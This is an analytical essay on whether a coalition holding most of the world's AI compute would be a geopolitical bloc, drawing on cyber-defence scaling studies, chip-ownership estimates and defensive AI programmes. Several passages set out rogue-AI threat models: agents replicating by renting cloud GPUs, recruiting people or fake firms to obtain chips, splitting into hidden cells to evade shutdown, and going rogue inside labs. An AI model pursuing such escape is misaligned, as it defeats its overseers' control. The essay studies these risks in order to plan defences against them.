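# Would a Defensive Coalition Holding Most AI Compute Be a Geopolitical Bloc?

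## How is friendly computing power supposed to defeat hostile AI?

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An actor with more of it can run more copies of a model and let each copy work for longer. Some writers on AI risk hope this advantage can be used for defence. They expect dangerous AI to appear eventually, either as rogue AI (a system acting outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it) or through misuse by people such as criminals and state hackers. They think the world can cope with this if friendly actors hold most compute and use it to find flaws, patch systems and stop attackers.

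Writers who say "friendly" also say "good", "safe" or "aligned", and none of these words refers to a particular country. But chips are located in particular countries and owned by particular companies, and governments can tell companies what to do. The holders of the friendly majority of computing power might therefore be a geopolitical bloc, meaning a group of politically aligned states that has a common rival, withholds benefits from outsiders and follows a leading state. That depends on who has to take part for the defence to work.

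### What compute buys a defender

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and each token takes a little compute. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself using software tools, uses a great many tokens. More compute therefore lets a defender run more agents for longer. Some agents search code for flaws and write patches, while others watch networks for unusual traffic or trace intruders through logs.

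More compute helps find security flaws. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, raised the budget on its private hacking tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the top budget cost about $10. These tasks tested attack, but a defender also has to find a flaw before repairing it, and the search is much the same.

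Patching is hard to do well. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put agents into hacking contests in which each team guards its own machines while trying to break into the other's. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when a defence counted only if the service stayed up, and to 15.2% when it had to keep out every intruder. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers'. Live defence may do better. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that agents which harden a system, monitor it and respond in real time held attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, depending on the configuration. In that study, a small model that a company can run on its own machines matched a leading model's defensive results, and in one complex scenario it detected the attacker ten times faster.

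Sheer volume seems to help least in tracing intruders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared models on questions about past intrusions while capping the number of tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than 100 calls and still levelled off below its competitors. Models did better when they used their tools in a disciplined way.

### The argument and its premises

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in July 2025 that if good people have 99%, 90% or 70% of the resources, the winner is "probably the side with more resources." He was discussing, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the worry that the good side might have 90% of the world's resources while the other side might need only 1% to destroy everything. Karnofsky could think of few historical cases that went that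 way, and he noted that the rule of law mostly holds even though police work under far more constraints than criminals do. He offered this as a default expectation, with odds better than even, and allowed that biological weapons might be an exception. He has also described an institutional version of this hope, in which "safe actors" team up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them, using means that include standards and monitoring.

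The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). His last point is that humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad aims, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is Kim Jong Un, who might have conquered the world with North Korea's arsenal two centuries ago but today leads a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per head. Barak then proposes measuring intelligence, to a first approximation, in units of compute, and sorting compute by whether it is used for attack, defense, or neutral activity for profit.

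Put together, the compute-majority argument has four premises:

1. Attackers hold little compute. Karnofsky's late-coming rogue actor is "behind" and "out-resourced".
2. Friendly actors hold most of it. Karnofsky's figure is "90% of the resources".
3. Friendly actors use it for defence. In Barak's terms, what goes into "defense, policing, safety" has to exceed what "criminals, terrorist groups, and rogue states" spend.
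4. Quantity decides the contest. The present equilibrium should last "as long as defender intelligence dominates attacker intelligence", as Barak writes.

Neither author lays it out this way, and Barak's version doesn't require a literal majority, because he compares defenders' compute only with attackers' and leaves out neutral compute. On his account, defenders could prevail with 5% of the world's compute if attackers had 0.1%, and defence could fail if friendly owners held 60% but used nearly all of it to make money.

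### Could an attacker get much compute?

In 2024 the discussion focused on AI that spreads by itself. Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, described an agent that rents a cloud machine, installs a copy of itself on it and pays the bill from its own earnings. If a GPU, the chip that does most AI work, costs $1 an hour and the agent can steadily earn $1 an hour, the number of copies can grow exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to plateau somewhere, but thought an agent able to adapt and hide would be past the point of no return, because it could spread again if it survived in just one place.

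Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took a middle position in a comment. Wijk argued that shutting down every rogue agent would be very hard, because anyone can buy or rent GPUs with hardly any identity checks. An agent could recruit people to buy them in shops or set up fake start-ups to order them, and then split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. But Wijk expressly declined to claim that rogue AIs could get hold of 5% or more of all GPUs, and thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. So someone who took the threat seriously still accepted premise 1. Wijk also imagined "the US + allies" confiscating the chips, an effort that would fail if some other countries adopted laxer rules.

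METR later defined the threat more precisely as rogue replication, an AI's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. In late 2025, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. Even a deliberately aggressive extrapolation put that task length at under 13.5 hours by April 2026, and METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months. Model size was another obstacle. A security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice.

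Those judgements may not hold for later AI systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that they could plausibly start small ones but could not yet make them highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

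The newer scenario weakens premise 2 as well as premise 1. An agent that escapes into the wild has to acquire chips, whereas one that goes rogue inside a leading company presumably starts on the company's own chips, which everybody had counted as friendly. A commenter on Barak's essay made a similar argument, saying that AIs are far more alike than people are, that the strongest can copy itself until it occupies most of the compute, and that if one developer fails at alignment, the others will probably fail for the same reason. Another commenter replied that different firms would produce AIs with quite different values. If so, a friendly majority is safer partly because it consists of several independent parties, and a tightly unified coalition running one model would lose some of that safety.

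### Does the larger side win?

The plainest statement of premise 4 is in the blog post *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, which argued in April 2026 that a defender must use more tokens to find a system's holes than attackers will use to exploit them, and that cleverness doesn't help. The title refers to the method behind some cryptocurrencies, in which doing more calculation gives a better chance of winning a reward. The post drew on AISI's test of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced and, because it was so capable at hacking, had given only to makers of critical software. AISI set the model to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, or $12,500, and AISI expected better results with more compute. Later models improved further. The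 Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos also beat AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the comparison is wrong. Anyone who keeps trying will solve a proof-of-work puzzle but may never find a given bug, because repeated runs of a model over the same code begin to retrace the same paths. From then on, only a more intelligent model finds anything new. The example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises from several oversights in combination. Weaker models flag individual oversights or mistake harmless code for a fault, but never work out how the oversights combine, however many tokens they get. In this view, the advantage comes from "better models, and faster access to such models". Training and serving the best models still takes a great deal of compute, but if this view is right,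 a decision about who may use one could matter more than a very large number of chips.

AISI's logarithmic finding is another reason not to take "majority" literally. If success grows with each doubling of compute, one side's advantage depends on how many doublings it is ahead. A 60–40 split puts it about 0.6 of a doubling ahead, 90–10 about 3.2, and 99–1 about 6.6. AISI illustrates its finding with a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or a little over 5 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, a 60–40 majority adds about 3 points on a hard task. This estimate is crude, partly because the side with more compute can also work on more systems at once, but it suggests that a bare majority helps little and overwhelming superiority helps a good deal. Barak appears to agree. He told a commenter that hostile AIs have to be "completely dominated",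 and that he had in mind the ratio between the nuclear forces of the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia.

Defenders can benefit when both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) studies the offence-defence balance, meaning how much effort an attacker needs compared with the defender who wants to stop the attack. In its simple models, growing investment on both sides favours offence at low levels and defence at high levels. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and each side, searching separately, finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use the flaws it finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and about one when it is 0.99. The two sides are equally capable in each case, so the defender benefits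 from a nearly complete search even without a majority of computing power.

The toy case assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and someone has to install it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this as a race that defenders lose unless the attackers' growth stays below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they fix them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery fails to keep pace with the attackers and the number of exploits grows without bound. A coalition could therefore own nearly all the world's chips and still lose if it neglected either discovery or patching. Patching may depend on the owners of old machines, who can be slow to install updates however much computing power the coalition has.

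Defensive AI can itself become a target. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) takes the ratio of what one more unit of AI investment gains the attacker to what it gains the defender. Part of the attacker's gain comes from degrading the defender's AI tools, and that part grows from zero as the defender deploys more of them. An early defensive lead can therefore shrink as the defender adds to it. This result is theoretical and gives no date or size for the effect, but it is a reason not to assume that adding defensive compute always helps at the same rate.

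Cyber defence is also the favourable case for the argument, because AI can search and repair software as fast as its compute allows, while vaccines and air filters have to be made in factories. Another of Barak's commenters expected superintelligent AI to produce a century's worth of technology in about five years, including many lethal inventions, and doubted that aligned AIs would find a defence against every one in time. Barak took this to mean that defence would cost infinitely more than offence, and saw no reason why it should. The commenter had not meant that, and expected the ratio to be finite for the vast majority of dangerous technologies, but argued that a finite cost can still be too high. Stopping an asteroid is possible in principle, for example, but a civilisation in 1825 could not have done it within a few years. This seems right, and it limits how much protection a compute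 majority can guarantee. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised much of the essay's reasoning, still thought a war against a rogue AI was potentially winnable, even if the AI was substantially more capable than humans.

### "Not hostile" does not mean "enlisted"

Most non-hostile compute serves chatbots, ranks advertisements and trains the next model, rather than defending against hostile AI. Barak counts this compute as neutral, and he asks for a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. Karnofsky expects more of the defense to happen by itself. He pictures well-behaved AIs running most of the economy and detecting and sabotaging the bad ones as they work.

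The difference between owning compute and using it for defence can decide the outcome. If friendly actors own 90% of the world's compute and use 1% of it for defence, they are defending with 0.9% of the total. An attacker who owns 2% and uses all of it to attack has more than twice as much. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the favourable scaling result likewise helps only companies that invest in defence, and that some attack against no defence always favours the attacker.

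Governments have another reason to hold back. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* uses two games in which a state that discovers a software flaw can either tell the vendor, so that everyone gets the repair, or keep the flaw as a weapon and remain exposed to it. States can only stockpile flaws in the first game, but can also attack in the second. In both games, at least one state does better by going on the offensive, so mutual defence is not a stable outcome. A friendly government may therefore use its compute to find flaws without helping anyone patch them.

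### Friendly towards which threat?

Which actors are friendly depends on the threat, but Premise 2 is worded as though they were the same people every time. If an AI escaped from a laboratory and began breaking into machines everywhere, Chinese banks and ministries would be among its targets. The people in charge of a Chinese state data centre would then have their own reasons to hunt it down, and their compute would be friendly. In a Chinese espionage campaign against American companies, the same chips may be used for the attack. From Beijing's point of view, the same is true of an American intelligence agency's data centre.

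The friendly share of the world's compute depends on the attacker. Against an escaped AI, it could include nearly everything the AI has not captured. Criminal gangs also have few open defenders, though some states may tolerate them. If the attacker is a major state, its compute counts as hostile instead of friendly, which weakens premises 1 and 2, and many bystanders will prefer not to take sides. The remaining friends might still have enough compute, but they would certainly lack the superiority that Barak had in mind with North Korea.

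The hidden political premise is that one group of actors is always the defender, whatever the threat. Karnofsky does not need this premise, because he sorts companies by how many precautions they take and counts an actor as safe even if it is safe by luck. Barak comes closer to needing it, because his attackers include "rogue states" and he models a contained superintelligence as a country that other countries contain.

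### Four marks of a bloc

"Bloc" is a loose word, and an argument about whether a defensive coalition would be one can go on for ever unless somebody fixes the meaning. The working test here is a stipulation with four marks:

1. The coalition chooses members by political alignment, and not by whether they hold useful compute or have systems that need protection.
2. The members have a rival in common, and the rival is a state or group of states. An escaped AI does not count.
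3. Outsiders go without benefits that members receive, such as patches, early warnings or access to the best models.
4. A leading state can direct the other members or cut them off.

A coalition can have some of these marks and lack others. For example, a coalition that sent its patches to the whole world but took instructions from Washington would have the fourth mark but not the third.

Against rogue AI, the compute-majority argument requires none of these marks. Turning away a government that is willing to help would only make the majority smaller. Against a hostile state, the threat itself creates the second mark, and the first tends to follow because few governments will join a defence against their own partner. The third and fourth do not follow from the argument in either case. They depend on who owns the chips and models, and on the terms the owners set for other countries' use.

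## Whose computing power would make up the majority?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 25%, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. If these five companies count as friendly, friendly companies already hold a majority of AI compute.

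### Where the 71% comes from

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates each chipmaker's output from its revenue and prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has told investors that the largest cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that revenue using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding rapidly. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%. Epoch assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

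Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Google had about 5 million of them.

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether we count chips or computing power. Using a different set of Epoch's data, 何映辰 (2026) reported from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, since real performance depends on the task.

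The ownership data also have gaps. They cover only five chipmakers, which leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for itself. The 5% share for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including them would add about 3 percentage points to China's share at the median, or 8 at the top of the range. Epoch also has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, who hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. But the five hyperscalers would still have a majority unless the estimate of their share is more than 20 points too high.

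### Owner, user, location and law

A company from one country may own a chip, rent it to a company from another and keep it in a third. Oracle, for example, rents AI compute to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Epoch AI notes that Oracle's data centres for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. If one of them is in Malaysia, its chips are American by owner, Chinese by user and Malaysian by location. Counting by law doesn't give a single answer, because American law binds Oracle, Malaysian law applies to the building and Chinese law binds the customer. Washington could forbid the rental, but in a dispute with Beijing, whether this compute counted toward the American side could depend on how quickly Oracle cut off its customer.

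Such arrangements are common enough to change the totals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the deal covers nearly 0.2% of the world's compute. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity being built in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented and smuggled chips as well as those that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is 14% of the world's compute, almost three times the share in the ownership data. The estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24%.

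| Count by | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 71% for the five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5%, or about 8% with smuggled chips |
| User | About 31% for five leading AI developers alone | About 14%, including rented and smuggled chips |
| Location | 72% | About 10% |
| Law that binds the owner | The five hyperscalers' 71%, plus other American owners | Just over 5%, plus smuggled chips whose holders are in China |

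The location figures come from customs records and cover compute sold since 2022. The 72% location figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since the location figure includes other companies' chips in America and excludes the hyperscalers' chips abroad.

Counting compute by whose law governs it gives nearly the same totals as counting it by owner, because a company normally answers to the government of the country where it has its headquarters. But American law also reaches some foreign owners. The United States uses export controls, which require a licence before a technology goes to foreign persons, to influence which chips other countries can buy. It has also warned that buyers of Huawei's AI chips may face penalties. Renting is much less restricted. Epoch AI says Chinese customers are generally permitted to use chips located abroad, subject to limits on what they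 do with them and checks against sanctions lists.

None of these counts shows that a government can decide how the chips are used. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between what a country's companies do and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, for example, but only one is on Swiss soil, while Vietnam's companies hold one position and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection is enough to establish government control. The same caution applies to data centres. A government may be able to tax a company, inspect it or forbid it to serve a customer, but have no legal power to make it spend half its compute on finding software flaws if it is unwilling.

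### What the chips are doing now

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use much less compute than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025 for research, training and running finished models. In H100-equivalents, the median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of all the compute sold by then.

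Their share of the compute that was running was higher, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would have been using 38% of the running compute in the first case and 51% in the second, so they probably used less than half.

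OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal transferred the use of about 1.5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 from one developer to another without changing who owned the chips. A defensive coalition that wanted to run Anthropic's models at scale would need both Anthropic's permission and someone else's chips. If antirez is right that better models matter more than repeated attempts, counting only chip owners would leave out some of the most important members.

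Most of the remaining compute does ordinary commercial work. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. In mid-2025, Meta was splitting its compute roughly equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Frontier developers serve customers too. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run products for around a billion people and the other half for research and training.

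Epoch AI sorts the hyperscalers' use of compute into cloud rental, their own AI laboratories, and AI in their products. Some defensive work must occur in all three, for instance when a bank rents chips to check its software. But the data don't include a figure for enlisted compute, the part of friendly compute that somebody uses for defence, and it is presumably a small part of the 71%. Increasing it quickly would mean taking chips from paying customers, some of whom have multi-year contracts.

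### A world of 100 units

Imagine that all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 comes to 100 units, and divide it by owner:

| Owner | Units |
|---|---|
| Google | 25 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46 |
| CoreWeave | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 3 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 5 |
| Smuggled into China | 3 |
| Everyone else | 14 |

The five hyperscalers, all headquartered in the United States, together hold 71 units, close to the lowest figure Karnofsky imagined for the good side. If all five took part, the coalition would have a majority without any chips from allied states. It would also need permission from few host countries, since 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

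If Google refused to join, the other four hyperscalers would have 46 units. Google is the only hyperscaler that could break the majority alone, because it is the only one with more than 21 units. But CoreWeave and SpaceXAI are also American, and their 7 units would bring the coalition back up to 53. If CoreWeave also refused, the total would fall to 49, and a few units from Canada or France could then decide whether the coalition had a majority. With margins this small, nobody could be sure of that from the present estimates.

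The companies and governments of allied countries hold only part of the last 14 units, because smaller American firms hold some of them. Nvidia uses the marketing term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own computing power. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They matter to those countries but add little to the coalition's total.

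In the same table, the world outside the seven American companies in the first four rows has only 22 units, even counting China. A majority therefore has to include at least some of those companies, and together they can form one without any other country.

A compute majority can therefore exist through one country's jurisdiction alone. The United States doesn't need a treaty or other states' consent to bring these companies under its law. A geopolitical bloc by definition contains several states, so such a majority doesn't have to be one. Allies might join for other reasons, such as sharing warnings or protecting their own networks, but they would have little computing power to bargain with. That would make it easier for Washington to set the terms, though it wouldn't necessarily use them to exclude anyone.

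### How long the majority might last

The ownership shares are for the end of 2025 and are going out of date quickly, but Epoch AI had listed no newer ones by late November 2026. Josh You and a colleague found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, and the chips on which the 71% is based will make up less than two-fifths of it.

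This arithmetic still leaves the majority fairly safe. The five hyperscalers began 2026 with about 14 million H100-equivalents. To hold half of the larger stock they would need nearly 27 million, which they would reach by buying about 37% of the new compute. In the quarter ending in January 2026 they provided slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, even after other customers' purchases had grown faster than theirs. The geographical trend also favours the United States, which took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何映辰.

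Google's future share of the world's compute is harder to predict. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second and equal to a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025. But Google no longer keeps every TPU. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth, and Epoch AI expected it to own 10% to 20% of those produced in 2026. A rise or fall in Google's share would change its ability to deny the coalition a majority by refusing to join.

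All this new compute depends on Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips. Packaging joins the processor to its memory and makes it ready to install. Without Taiwan's agreement, the United States could still use the chips it has, but it would struggle to replace them or add more. The world's stock is more than doubling each year, so a country that stopped receiving chips could lose its majority quite soon if deliveries to others continued.

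## Do the AI and cloud companies act as one side?

A few American companies own enough chips for a compute majority, but the defence also depends on them working together. The best-known attempt at this is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Its members, many of whom compete with one another, share a model and some of what they learn from using it, but the programme does not pool their chips.

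### How Project Glasswing works

Glasswing gives its members Claude Mythos Preview, the model that AISI tested by having it try to take over a simulated company network. Its skill at hacking came from its skill at programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled people could still beat it at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

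Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for attacks, so it gave access only to selected organisations. It expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

On April 7 Anthropic named 12 launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The launch partners included three of the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips.

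Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Members can use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so Google earns money from a model that competes with its own Gemini models. Members have little obligation to cooperate. Anthropic said partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able". JPMorganChase's security chief, quoted by ASIS International, said the bank would evaluate the tools "on our own terms".

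The credits also buy little compute by world standards. At $1 per GPU-hour, the price in Segerie's example, $100 million would rent about 11,400 GPUs for a year. If each counts as one H100, that is less than 0.06% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Members can also spend their own money on defence, which would raise the total.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of them as suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a report that NATO was among those with access.

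Members mainly use the model to find suspected flaws in their own code. People check which ones are real, and then someone writes, tests and ships a patch. Many members have the model write the patch as well. They also use it to check new software before release, simulate attacks, detect intruders and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. One member bank used it to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

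### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of web traffic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

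Mozilla could repair Firefox because it controls the code. Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has proved harder. Anthropic scans it separately, sends most of the findings it wants checked to outside security firms, and reports flaws to the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for Mythos and its other models as of November 2:

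| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check, so the stages don't form a simple sequence. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

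The security company VulnCheck thinks the record is worse. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. He also found 1,654 duplicates, and argued that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and judged that 19 described no vulnerability.

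Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate and Stenberg's experience can both be accurate, because the firms did not review everything sent to maintainers. The rate also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing a notice. Anthropic's dashboard gives a total almost three times Garrity's. By either count, the shortage is of people who can check reports and repair code, not of chips.

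### OpenAI's competing programme

OpenAI runs its own defensive effort, Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as a direct challenge to Mythos. Daybreak relies on Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that verifies who users are and then relaxes some of the model's refusals.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. If a defender asks for a working attack on a known flaw, to check that a patch stops it, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the attack and tests it in a closed environment, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live website, but is limited to a smaller group of users who have passed stricter checks. OpenAI intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber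 to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than much better at hacking.

OpenAI sold the underlying model to everyone and restricted particular uses of it, whereas Anthropic in April kept its whole model from the public. The two approaches have since become more similar. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos-class model that blocks some high-risk requests, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to existing members.

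Security companies often work with both developers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all launch partners in Glasswing, among the firms that build OpenAI's models into their products and services. cURL has also received help from both developers. According to ITPro, it is one of more than 30 open-source projects that joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to help maintainers fix the flaws found in their code.

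So the companies are not divided into two closed camps, but the developers do compete for the same customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* noted that OpenAI expanded Daybreak while a US export control was keeping Anthropic's newest models out of use. The rivalry helped defenders, because those who had lost one supplier could turn to another. But when two searches of the same code are not coordinated, an overworked maintainer can receive the same bug report twice.

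### What the signers of the August letter promised

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter calling for a "global surge in cyber defense". The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mastercard, Visa and several security firms (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). TechInformed later reported more than 150 signatories.

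OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* starts from three principles: present security is inadequate, more defenders should have capable AI, and the response must be collective. The security company SpecterOps said it signed because it agreed with these principles (Frank, 2026, *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*).

The signers then list tasks for each group. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses. Security companies should help operators of hospitals and water systems use AI tools, and share what they know about attackers. Governments should pay for defence where essential services can't afford it, coordinate across borders and widen trusted access. AI developers should provide models, "significant funding" and training, and should be able to trace what their agents do.

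The letter is not binding. It sets no sums of money, deadlines or share of compute to reserve for defence, and it creates no body to check whether signers do what it asks. An AI company could sign it and still use every chip for commercial work. The letter is some evidence of common purpose, since direct competitors accepted the same description of the threat and the same broad remedies, but signing required little of them. They also agreed that "no single company should control the future", which rivals can easily accept.

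### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. As Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it freely in Pentagon work.

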